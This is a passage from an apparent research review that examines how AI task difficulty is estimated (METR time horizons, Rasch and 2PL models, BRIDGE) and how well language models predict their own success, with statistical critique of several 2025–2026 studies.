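Task lengths based on human times also depend on how the times are averaged and whose attempts count. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the arithmetic mean is 2.5. One of the main researchers behind METR's original study says that switching to the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25% in the real data too. METR also ignores failed human attempts. If it counted a person who gave up after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six, its estimates of task length would rise. Hiring faster engineers would lower them.

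The choice of curve can have odd effects. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallow, and a shallow curve takes longer to fall to 50%. Of the alternatives METR tried, a curve with the same slope for all AI models best predicted results on held-out groups of tasks. This is the Rasch model with b = β log t.

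Even perfectly measured human times would be an imperfect guide to difficulty for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If β = 0.6, METR's formula gives GPT-5 a 46% to 56% chance of success on every task in that range. With a 50% chance, it would succeed on all of six attempts only once in 64 times, so these tasks must differ greatly in how hard they are for GPT-5.

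The gap between subjects is even larger. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. For an AI model, a visual task that takes a person two minutes can be as hard as a software task that takes them 80 to 200 minutes.

The supply of hard tasks can also run out. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with much longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive, which makes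 other ways of estimating difficulty more appealing.

### Letting results correct the human times

Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's data with a Bayesian 2PL in which human time predicts difficulty but doesn't fix it:

b = intercept + slope × log(human time) + deviation

If AI models keep failing a short task, its deviation becomes positive and its estimated difficulty rises. Moss found that a straight line in log time describes the average well, but that tasks of the same length vary widely around it.

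This variation affects what an 80% horizon means. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty for its length, and the difficulty of tasks of that length has a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. The model's average success rate across these tasks is only about 70%, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen tasks. METR had reported about 15 minutes, and Moss concluded that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten.

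Commenters from METR objected that their curve already describes randomly chosen tasks, because they fit it to every attempt at every task, easy or hard. In the example, their curve would estimate the 70%, not the 80%. Moss accepted that METR's figure does not describe a task of average difficulty, but doubted that it describes a random one, since METR never explicitly averages over the deviations. METR's objection seems right. At each length, the fit includes easy and hard tasks in the proportions in which they occur, so it needs no separate averaging step, although a logistic curve may not match the true average exactly.

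A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The difference may be because Moss's deviations include errors in the human times. The statistician counted only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks with measured human times. If an expert's estimate for one of the others is too short, the task looks unusually hard for AI. Moss treated all human times as known and acknowledged that this makes the uncertainty intervals too narrow. The dispute matters less for the rate of progress, where Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months is close to METR's.

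Moss's equation is a useful compromise for a joint model. The time humans need for a task provides a first estimate of its difficulty when few AI models have attempted it, and AI results can correct that estimate as they accumulate.

### BRIDGE

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala et al., 2026) estimates difficulty from AI results alone, then relates it to human time. It fits a 2PL to records of success and failure on five sets of tasks: 170 from METR, 500 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, 38 machine learning competitions from MLE-bench, professional tasks from GDPval, and hacking challenges from Cybench. Each competition counts as three tasks: submitting a valid entry, beating the median entry and winning a medal. Where METR had run a model on a task more than once, the model passes if it succeeded in at least half of its attempts. About half of all model–task pairs have a result.

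The second step is a regression on the METR tasks, which have human times:

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The fit has an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of b corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. Human time played no part in estimating b, so this is good evidence that tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder for AI. But the tasks range from about a second to many hours, and such a wide range makes a high R² easier to achieve. If the natural logarithms of the task lengths have a standard deviation of 3, then even with an R² of 0.81, the fit's estimate of a single task's length is typically off by a factor of 3.7.

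Liu and colleagues then predicted human times for tasks outside METR's set and compared them with recorded ones. They also tried two simpler methods, using the average success rate in place of b and asking language models to estimate the times from the task descriptions.

| Source of the prediction | SWE-bench Verified: correct time band | Cybench: within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE | 41.6% | 12 of 13 |
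| Average success rate | 38.6% | 2 of 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.0% | 5 of 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.6% | 1 of 13 |

The Cybench result is impressive but is based on 13 tasks. The SWE-bench result is weaker than it looks because 261 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are in one of its four time bands, 15 minutes to an hour. Placing every task in that band would be right 52% of the time without distinguishing longer tasks from shorter ones.

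Both language models consistently overestimated how long the Cybench tasks took humans. If such a model also overpredicted its own success on those tasks, it would be hard to argue that its perceived difficulty, d, was too low.

To track progress, Liu and colleagues took the most capable model released in each two-month window and converted its ability into human time. The resulting horizon doubled about every 6 months, close to the 7 months in METR's original study. The two methods agree less on the length of the horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, the best model at the end of 2025, BRIDGE gives about two hours, while METR's estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

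Liu and colleagues say the method can forecast capabilities without human time annotations. It doesn't need them for new tasks, but it still needs them to set the scale. The AI results alone imply only that the best models gained about 1.7 units of ability a year. Converting this into a doubling every 6 months requires a factor of 2.26 per unit, which comes from METR's human times. With a factor of 1.8, the same results would imply a doubling every 8.3 months.

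The sets of tasks also have few AI models in common. Only 14 of the models that Liu and colleagues list, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, have results on METR's tasks, and only six of those also have results on SWE-bench. None has results on both METR's tasks and either GDPval or MLE-bench, so the time scale is linked to those two benchmarks only indirectly, through models tested on SWE-bench or Cybench.

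### Few models, and related ones

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods by simulating 18,000 conditions based on six language model benchmarks. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable task parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a normal distribution. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites the paper's finding that 30 test-takers are too few to recover task parameters well.

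A simple case shows the scale of the problem. If N independent models have the same known ability and each solves a task with probability p, the standard error of its difficulty under the Rasch model is roughly

SE(b) = 1 / √(N × p(1 − p))

| Independent models | SE if p = 50% | SE if p = 5% | Chance that no model succeeds if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.6% |
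| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.15 | Almost zero |

Difficulty estimates are least precise for the hardest and easiest tasks. Pools of more than 100 models do exist. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, for example, uses 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks.

The precision is lower still when models are related, because their results are correlated. Suppose 20 models come from five families of four, and the unexplained parts of their results on a task correlate at 0.5 within each family. They then provide only as much information about the task's difficulty as 8 independent models, and the standard error at p = 50% rises from 0.45 to 0.71. Most of the entries in BRIDGE are coding agents with results only on SWE-bench, and many of them combine the same few language models with different software. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, although *Model or Scaffold?*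 cites evidence that changing this software can move a model's score by up to 30 percentage points.

If every model fails a task, any finite estimate of its difficulty comes from the prior, so Liu and colleagues excluded Cybench tasks that no model had solved. Excluding them would be a serious mistake in a study of self-predictions, because it can hide overconfidence. Suppose models solve none of 20 tasks and 60% of another 80, and give themselves a 70% chance of success on every task. They are overconfident by 22 points on the whole set, but only by 10 points once the unsolved tasks are excluded. The time people take can still measure the difficulty of tasks that no model solves, although METR has to estimate it for any that people also fail.

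### Using the probability of the correct option

When there are few models, researchers can try to learn more from each one. On multiple-choice questions, some models reveal the probability they assign to each option. Takayama and Shimizu combine the probability of the correct option with ordinary right/wrong results in a single 2PL. If a model assigns 0.7 to the correct option, its result is 0.7 instead of 1 or 0, and the equation for estimating ability keeps the same form:

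Σ a_j (result_j − expected result_j) = 0

The sum is over tasks j, and each result can be a fraction or just 1 or 0. The method assumes both kinds of result have the same average, given the model's ability and the task's parameters.

The probability a model assigns to the correct option is a graded result, so it is evidence of the model's ability, not a self-prediction. A model that assigns 0.9 to a wrong option and 0.05 to the correct one gets a result of 0.05, however confident it is. Takayama and Shimizu treat stated confidence as a separate measurement problem and warn against using it in place of the probability of the correct option.

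A fractional result is never noisier than a right/wrong result with the same average. In the simulations, a right/wrong result with an average of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, while a probability with the same average has a variance of 0.0121, so one probability is as informative as about 20 right/wrong attempts. This probably overstates the benefit for estimating difficulty, because the simulated probabilities stay close to the 2PL curve. A real model may be unusually good or bad at a particular task, and measuring its results more precisely doesn't change that.

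Takayama and Shimizu simulated 100 models on 100 tasks, with five repeated measurements of each type. Probabilities alone gave the most accurate estimates. Using both types for every model was less accurate, despite using twice as much data, because the method gives every measurement the same weight. For example, the plain average of two readings with variances of 1 and 20 has a variance of 5.25, compared with 1 for the first reading alone.

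The same problem appeared when new models were added to an existing group. Adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 with right/wrong results improved the task parameter estimates slightly more than adding 100 with right/wrong results. But adding models with right/wrong results to a group with probabilities at first made these estimates worse. The ability estimates of the original models changed little in either case, since they depend mainly on each model's own answers.

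The MMLU application uses probabilities for 6,487 model entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard and right/wrong results for 79 from HELM, a set of evaluations from Stanford University. The two sources overlap in 22 models, which tended to get higher ability estimates from HELM. Much of this difference comes from how the two sources score answers. If a model assigns 0.6 to the correct option on every question, its average probability is 0.6, but its accuracy is 100% if it always picks its most probable option. This badly violates the assumption that the two averages are equal.

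With the task parameters held fixed, the typical standard error of the ability estimates for these 22 shared models was 0.126 from probabilities alone, 0.502 from right/wrong results alone and 0.175 from both. Combining the sources therefore made the estimates less precise than using probabilities alone, but it let Takayama and Shimizu include models whose probabilities are not available, such as an early version of GPT-4 Turbo.

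Even with thousands of entries, difficulty was undefined for 3,697 of the 14,042 questions because their estimated discrimination was zero. These included 121 of the 270 questions on high school mathematics. A single scale may also describe some subjects poorly. The main pattern of variation between models accounted for 64% of the variance in high school psychology but only 26% in abstract algebra. If several skills matter, a question's difficulty will depend on the model's strengths.

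### When the pool changes

A difficulty estimated from AI results depends on the group of AI models tested. Changing the group changes the scale's zero point and unit, which researchers can correct for, but it can also change which tasks are harder. In this invented example, the models in each group have equal ability.

| | Earlier pool | Later pool |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a long multiplication | 20% | 95% |
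| Success on an obscure historical fact | 50% | 60% |
| Difficulty of the multiplication minus difficulty of the fact | 1.39 | −2.54 |

Shifting or stretching the scale cannot make the two columns agree. A model that rates the multiplication as harder would seem to judge difficulty well when compared with the earlier pool's results and badly when compared with the later pool's, even though its self-predictions had not changed.

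Researchers can limit such changes by estimating the difficulties of some reference tasks once and holding them constant. They can then use new models' results on these tasks to place the models on the old scale, and use the same models' results on new tasks to place those tasks on it too. Alternatively, researchers can define the scale through a fixed group of models, as Takayama and Shimizu do by setting the average ability of the Open LLM Leaderboard entries to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in each subject. The scales for different subjects are still not comparable, because an ability of 1 in law or physics only means that a model is one standard deviation above the group's average in that subject.

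Reference sets also become less useful over time. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Reference tasks stop being useful when all new models solve them or when their answers enter training data. The scale also stays comparable only if the reference tasks keep the same relative difficulty for new models, and the multiplication example shows how relative difficulty can change. Researchers can check for this by re-estimating the reference difficulties from new models alone and looking for tasks that have moved relative to the others.

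### Tasks with known probabilities

For some tasks, researchers can calculate the chance of success directly. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, built a test called LifeEval from US life tables. Given a person's sex and minimum age, a model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. If k is the guess and r is the permitted error, the true probability is

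P = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

S_i is the chance of surviving to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it, so the chance of dying at age i is S_i × q_i. For an 80-year-old, suppose q_i is 6%, 6.5% and 7% at ages 80, 81 and 82. If a guess counts as correct when it is within one year, a guess of 81 has a 0.060 + 0.061 + 0.062 = 0.183 probability of being correct. Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as one minus this probability for the best possible guess, which requires no human labels or other AI models.

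Stated confidence in their 11 models, released in 2024 and 2025, changed too little with difficulty. When a guess had to be within one year to count as correct, average stated confidence was 34.2%, but 9.6% of guesses were correct. When it had to be within 20 years, average stated confidence was 80.5%, and 92.0% of guesses were correct. Between these two cases, the true log-odds rise by about 4.7 and the stated log-odds by about 2.1, which suggests an average sensitivity κ of roughly 0.44.

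This is better evidence of the hard-easy effect than most studies offer, because neither lucky results nor errors in estimated difficulty can produce it. Random variation in stated confidence could still contribute, but to explain the one-year figure alone, it would need a standard deviation of about 5 in log-odds, which would put most answers close to 0% or 100%.

The models differed widely in how much their overconfidence changed with difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured this by regressing overconfidence on difficulty. A slope of 0 means that overconfidence doesn't change with difficulty, and a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly responds to difficulty. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for the others. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of 80%.

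LifeEval is of little use for measuring ability, because the models' average scores were all between 48.4% and 54.5%, close to the maximum of 56.8%. Its difficulty also differs in kind from b, because under the Rasch model a sufficiently able AI can solve any task, but no amount of ability makes the date of a death predictable to within a year. LifeEval can therefore be used to test how a model's stated probabilities change with the true ones, but not to estimate the difficulty of programming tasks. It also covers only one unusual type of question, and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

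*ProbabilityBench* (2026) extends the approach to short written cases about peer review, covert transfers and credit risk. A known random process generates each case, so the researchers can compute the true probability. The cases follow fixed templates, so they vary less than real documents.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) derives a problem's difficulty from the complexity of the number or letter sequence it uses. Following algorithmic information theory, it measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence. Researchers can therefore predict a problem's difficulty before any person or AI model has solved it. These problems have definite answers, unlike LifeEval's questions, so more able models can do better on them. But researchers have no comparable way to calculate the difficulty of fixing a software bug, so they still need human completion times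 or results from other models.

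## How well do AI systems predict their own success?

Several studies have asked AI models to predict their own success and then checked the predictions against results. They usually report average overconfidence, which is relevant to the latent gap, and resolution, which depends on both a model's sensitivity to difficulty and any knowledge it has about particular tasks. None fits a joint model, so any link between their results and φ, κ or r is inferred.

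### Short coding tasks and costly failures

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 single-step Python tasks. They warned the models in the prompt that wrongly predicting success would lead to a very serious mistake, but every model still overestimated its success rate. Among the Claude models, each more capable model was less overconfident than the one before it. There was no trend among the Llama and GPT models.

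The results for resolution were different, as most models did better than chance at separating the tasks they solved from those they failed. Claude was again the only family whose resolution seemed to improve with capability, but most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models. Claude's resolution may since have levelled off. When models rated answers they had already given to MMLU questions, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.798 for Opus 4.5 and 0.792 for Opus 4.7.

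Every model attempted the same Python tasks, so differences in overconfidence suggest differences in the latent gap if the models perceive the tasks alike. But the comparison can't distinguish a model that overrates its own ability from one that underrates the difficulty of the tasks. The AUROC is also ambiguous, because a model can beat chance just by recognising tasks that are hard for every model. Even a model that knew its exact chance of success on each task would not get an AUROC of 1 when each task gets a single attempt. If its chance is 80% on half of the tasks and 20% on the rest, stating those chances gives an AUROC of 0.80.

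The second experiment offered each model nine of the dollar contracts in a row, and the model could see its earlier decisions and results. Half of the tasks came from a set that all the models had solved and half from a set that they had all failed, with some substitutions for two models released later. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one that predicted its success perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

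GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even throughout. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. But their AUROC improved only slightly, and every model's average stated chance of success stayed above 50% despite the failures it had seen.

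The higher profits therefore came mostly from caution. In the joint model's equation for yes/no answers, the cut-off t rose more than self-predicted ability φ fell. Some of this change may just be compliance, since the instructions encouraged it by telling the models to treat an accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence.

The choice of tasks also limits what the second experiment can show about residual knowledge. Its two sets, of 271 and 193 tasks, exclude the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed. Only those tasks could have shown whether a model's predictions reflect its particular strengths. A model that learns that half of these contracts fail may also have learned that the tasks are harder than they look, which would change perceived difficulty d rather than φ.

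### Before, during and after longer work

Barkan and colleagues expected a model's predictions to improve as it worked through a longer task. They tested this by giving ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per issue, and asking after every call for a new estimate of the chance of success. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The AUROC of the estimates was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call for four of the ten models, all from OpenAI.

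The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early on and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, but their confidence on tasks they would fail slowly caught up. The reasoning models did no better than the rest, even though they could use their reasoning this time.

Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks, 100 issues from SWE-bench Pro, whose fixes change an average of 107 lines across about four files. The estimates came from a separate agent built on the same model as the coding agent.

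| Average stated chance of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Reviewing the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Reviewing it with instructions to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
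| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Claude Opus 4.5 overestimated its success by 37 points before starting work, so the Claude models' progress on short Python tasks had not made them well calibrated on longer ones. Gemini's predictions averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks. Because κ appears to be so close to zero, κφ is a safer summary than φ.

For predictions made before the work, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, where 0.5 is chance. The 95% intervals for GPT and Claude run from about 0.5 to nearly 0.8, so the study provides much stronger evidence that the models are overconfident than that their predictions distinguish successes from failures.

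Confidence fell during the work, which seems to contradict what Barkan and colleagues found for the Sonnet models, but the setups differ. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues showed a second agent an incomplete record. Unfinished work may look unpromising to an outside reader, which would explain why Claude's average estimate rose from 17% to 61% once the patch was complete. The falling confidence was also uninformative, because average estimates for successful and failed attempts stayed within 5 points of each other throughout.

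Instructions to find bugs may have helped Gemini and Claude more than GPT. They lowered Gemini's estimates by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Larger drops on failed patches would improve resolution, but the difference between failed and successful patches was not statistically significant for either model.

A smaller test on 25 tasks compares how models judge their own patches and each other's. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Kaddour and colleagues interpret this as GPT favouring its own work and Gemini doing the opposite. A simpler explanation is that both models preferred GPT's patches, which succeeded more often on the full set of tasks. Both also greatly overrated the other model's patches, which suggests that much of the optimism is about the tasks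 or the patches rather than the model itself. However, judging a finished patch is different from predicting success in advance.

Estimates made during the work also depend on how well the current attempt is going. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separated this influence from that of the task itself by having a model attempt each task several times, so that confidence could be compared both between tasks and between attempts at the same task. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, with a proper scoring rule that compared its stated confidence with the final outcome. The trained model could tell from its first step which household tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Hathidara tested only one model, so its ability to predict which tasks it would fail might reflect residual knowledge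 or just recognition of tasks that are hard for models in general.

Hathidara also shows that pooling estimates from different steps can make AUROC misleading. On recorded household tasks, trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.681, but a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached 0.787. Attempts that have run for a long time have often gone wrong, so a high AUROC may reflect little more than how long each attempt has run.

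*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. They generally expected near-complete success beforehand and judged their performance more accurately afterwards. Judging success afterwards may be easier when there is a visible result, such as an object in the right place, than when success depends on hidden software tests.

### Sensitivity to difficulty

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. The confidence the models stated along with each answer changed little as the questions got harder. Xu and colleagues conclude that models are less sensitive to difficulty than people are. However, the human results come from Moore and Healy's quizzes, and the original questions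 were not available, so some of the difference may be due to the different questions.

The researchers then separated the two requests. One prompt showed ten questions and asked how many the model could answer correctly, and another asked for the answers. Compared with the usual method, this lowered average ECE from 23.2 to 13.2 points for GPT-4o, from 33.2 to 13.8 for Claude and from 27.0 to 14.5 for Llama. (The paper credits GPT-4o with a 58% reduction, but its results for individual subjects give 43% for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude.)

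Much of this improvement comes from a general drop in confidence. On college biology, where Claude got nearly 90% right, its ECE rose from 4.2 to 17.1 points, probably because it had become underconfident. In the joint model, a general drop in confidence would mostly appear as a fall in φ. Only GPT-4o's confidence clearly followed difficulty more closely.

GPT-4o also answered 100 open-ended questions from each of two other datasets. In both conditions below, it estimated how many of ten questions it would get right.

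| | NaturalQuestions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 74% | 36% |
| Estimate made while answering | 78% | 78% |
| Estimate made separately | 75% | 25% |

Between the two datasets, the log-odds of a correct answer fell by 1.6. GPT-4o's stated log-odds fell by 2.2 when it estimated its success separately, but did not fall when it made the estimate while answering. If perceived difficulty matches true difficulty, its sensitivity (κ) is about 1.4 with the separate prompt and 0 with the combined one. Researchers should therefore treat κ as a property of the model and question format together. The counts can't be used to measure residual knowledge, because they don't show which of the ten questions the model expected to get right.

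The prompt can also change φ. The models became more confident when Xu and colleagues told them to play an expert, and less confident when told to play a layperson. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the latent gap changed even though ability did not.

The more recent *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on computer tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The models were GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Before starting, each model saw only the task description and gave five estimates of its own success, which the researchers averaged. It then made up to 32 independent attempts. The tasks came from two benchmarks, TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the second was harder for all three models.

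All three were overconfident, by 2 to 3 percentage points more on the harder benchmark. Measured in percentage points, this increase looks like a lack of sensitivity to difficulty, but it doesn't when the averages are converted to log-odds.

| | TBLite: actual, stated | Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual, stated | Gap in log-odds on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73%, 86% | 62%, 77% | 0.8, 0.7 |
| Tmax-9B | 55%, 77% | 32%, 56% | 1.0, 1.0 |
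| Qwen3.5-9B | 42%, 80% | 22%, 63% | 1.7, 1.8 |

Each model's gap is nearly the same on both benchmarks, as we would expect if each model had a constant latent gap and a sensitivity close to 1. The calculation is rough, because the log-odds of an average generally differ from the average log-odds, and the models' predictions may vary less with difficulty within a benchmark than between benchmarks. Still, growing overconfidence in percentage points doesn't by itself show that a model's predictions fail to account for difficulty.

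Two tasks from the study illustrate residual knowledge and its absence. On the first, Qwen predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. On the second, both predicted 88%, but GLM succeeded 26 times and Qwen never did. Suvarna and colleagues picked these tasks as examples, so the tasks don't show which case is more common. The repeated attempts would allow a proper test, but it would be hard to estimate difficulty from three models, especially as Tmax is a further-trained version of Qwen. The published results also don't include an AUROC for the predictions.

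### Small changes to a task

A model that can accurately assess its own abilities should give the same assessment when a task is reworded. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to each write 136 science, technology, engineering and medical tasks that the model judged feasible, then confirm that it could do them. The researchers made three altered versions of every task by replacing technical terms with others from the same field, translating the instructions into German, French or Spanish, changing the numbers by about 15% and reordering lists. The model then had to either solve each version or declare it infeasible.

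GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rejected 79% of the altered tasks, Mistral 58% and Claude 46%. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models drew confidence from memorised problems and mistook this for an ability to reason.

The experiment can't support such a specific explanation. Every original task had already passed two checks of the model's confidence, so its judgement could change only from accepting a task to rejecting it. A model that rejected 79% of all tasks at random would get the same score as GPT-4o. The final prompt also differed from the earlier ones, and the researchers didn't report testing the unaltered tasks with it, so some of the rejections may come from the new prompt. Others may come from alterations that damaged the task, which could have gone unnoticed because the researchers checked only a tenth of the altered tasks by hand.

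In the joint model, the rejections could reflect a rise in perceived difficulty, a stricter cut-off for saying yes, or noise. Whether the rejections reduce residual knowledge depends on whether the AI systems' real chances of success also changed. The scoring didn't account for whether answers were correct, so we don't know if the systems were wrong to accept the original tasks or wrong to reject the altered ones.

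### Newer models

OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was still highly overconfident in August of that year. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each, then spent three weeks trying to settle them. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. The model gave the remaining 87 an average probability of 61.7% but settled only nine (10.3%).

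| Stated chance | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The 51-point difference is a poor estimate of the latent gap because the model chose the problems itself. Choosing problems for their high predictions favours those whose predictions are too high by chance. Suppose the true log-odds of success on open problems have a mean of −2.2, which is a 10% chance, and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the model's predictions are unbiased but contain noise with the same standard deviation. A problem rated at 62% would then have a true chance of about 30%. With these invented figures, selection alone would produce more than half of the observed difference.

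The predictions did help to rank the problems. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.1, and the successes weren't all independent, since a single line of argument settled three linked problems. A study of one model again can't separate residual knowledge from shared difficulty. Because the model kept only problems it rated at 50% or more, the results also provide little evidence about sensitivity below 50%.

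The evidence is less uniform for judgements that models make after doing the work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which models rebuilt a program and then guessed their score on hidden tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, while Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, often by more than 10 points.

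The result for Opus 5 may reflect its high ability more than cautious estimates, because its overall score of 96.8% left almost no room to overestimate. On one program where both models did very badly, scoring 7% and 14.5%, each estimated its score at about 70%. The researchers also asked the two older models to estimate their scores before they finished and the two newer ones afterwards, so the change between generations could partly reflect the timing.

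Other tests measure how confident recent models are in answers they have already given. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 used lower values more often. Overconfidence varies between tests, however. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found an ECE of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Kaddour and colleagues found an ECE of 0.77 for the slightly older Gemini 3 Pro when it stated its confidence before attempting software tasks, so the kind of task and the way of asking may matter more than the model's generation.

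No published test appears to measure how well GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 predicts its own success. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 to estimate how long they would take to complete tasks, and the estimates tended to be too long. But a model can misjudge its speed and still predict its chance of success accurately.

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and GLM-5.2 were therefore also overconfident before starting work, though GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra ranked its chances of success better than random guessing would. Other findings so far come only from models from 2025 or earlier. For example, models became more cautious after failed contracts, the Sonnet models grew more confident during a task, asking for confidence separately helped, and rewording changed models' judgements.

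## What have the first such analyses of language models found?

Two studies from 2026 come close to jointly modelling results and self-predictions. Chen and colleagues use a two-stage analysis based on the Rasch model, while Moran and Whiting analyse each table separately and then compare the patterns. Neither estimates self-predicted ability or sensitivity, but together they give a first idea of how models judge difficulty and how well they predict their own particular strengths.

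### A Rasch-based measure of self-assessment

Chen and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from MedXpertQA, a benchmark of expert-level medical questions, and gave them to 20 models under five prompting styles, such as a plain request and an instruction to reason step by step. They treated each combination of model and prompt as a separate test-taker and fitted a Rasch model to the resulting 100-by-100 table. Ninety questions fitted well, and the other ten fell slightly outside the usual range.

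The fitted model gives each AI system a chance of error on each question. In the second stage, the AI system saw the question again, together with the answer it had given to the plain prompt, and stated the probability that this answer was wrong. It could then revise the answer. Latent Confidence Alignment Error, or LCAE, is the cross-entropy between the two chances:

LCAE = −average of [e × ln(1 − c) + (1 − e) × ln(c)]

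Here e is the chance of error under the Rasch model, c is the stated chance that the answer is right, and the average is over the 100 questions. Lower scores are better.

The baseline prompt contained only the question and the answer. Another version added a hint about difficulty, which was the Rasch model's estimate of the chance of getting the question wrong, averaged across all test-takers. In the reflection condition, the model could choose to think further before replying, by narrowing down the plausible diagnoses, checking them against the clinical features and looking for missing information. The last condition combined the hint with reflection.

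| | Ability | LCAE, baseline | With reflection | With difficulty hint | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.677 | 1.058 | 1.038 | 0.999 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.445 | 4.129 | 5.870 | 1.588 | 1.717 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.631 | 1.308 | 1.423 | 1.021 | 1.081 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.376 | 1.440 | 1.528 | 0.947 | 0.866 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.220 | 2.725 | 2.635 | 2.673 | 2.233 |

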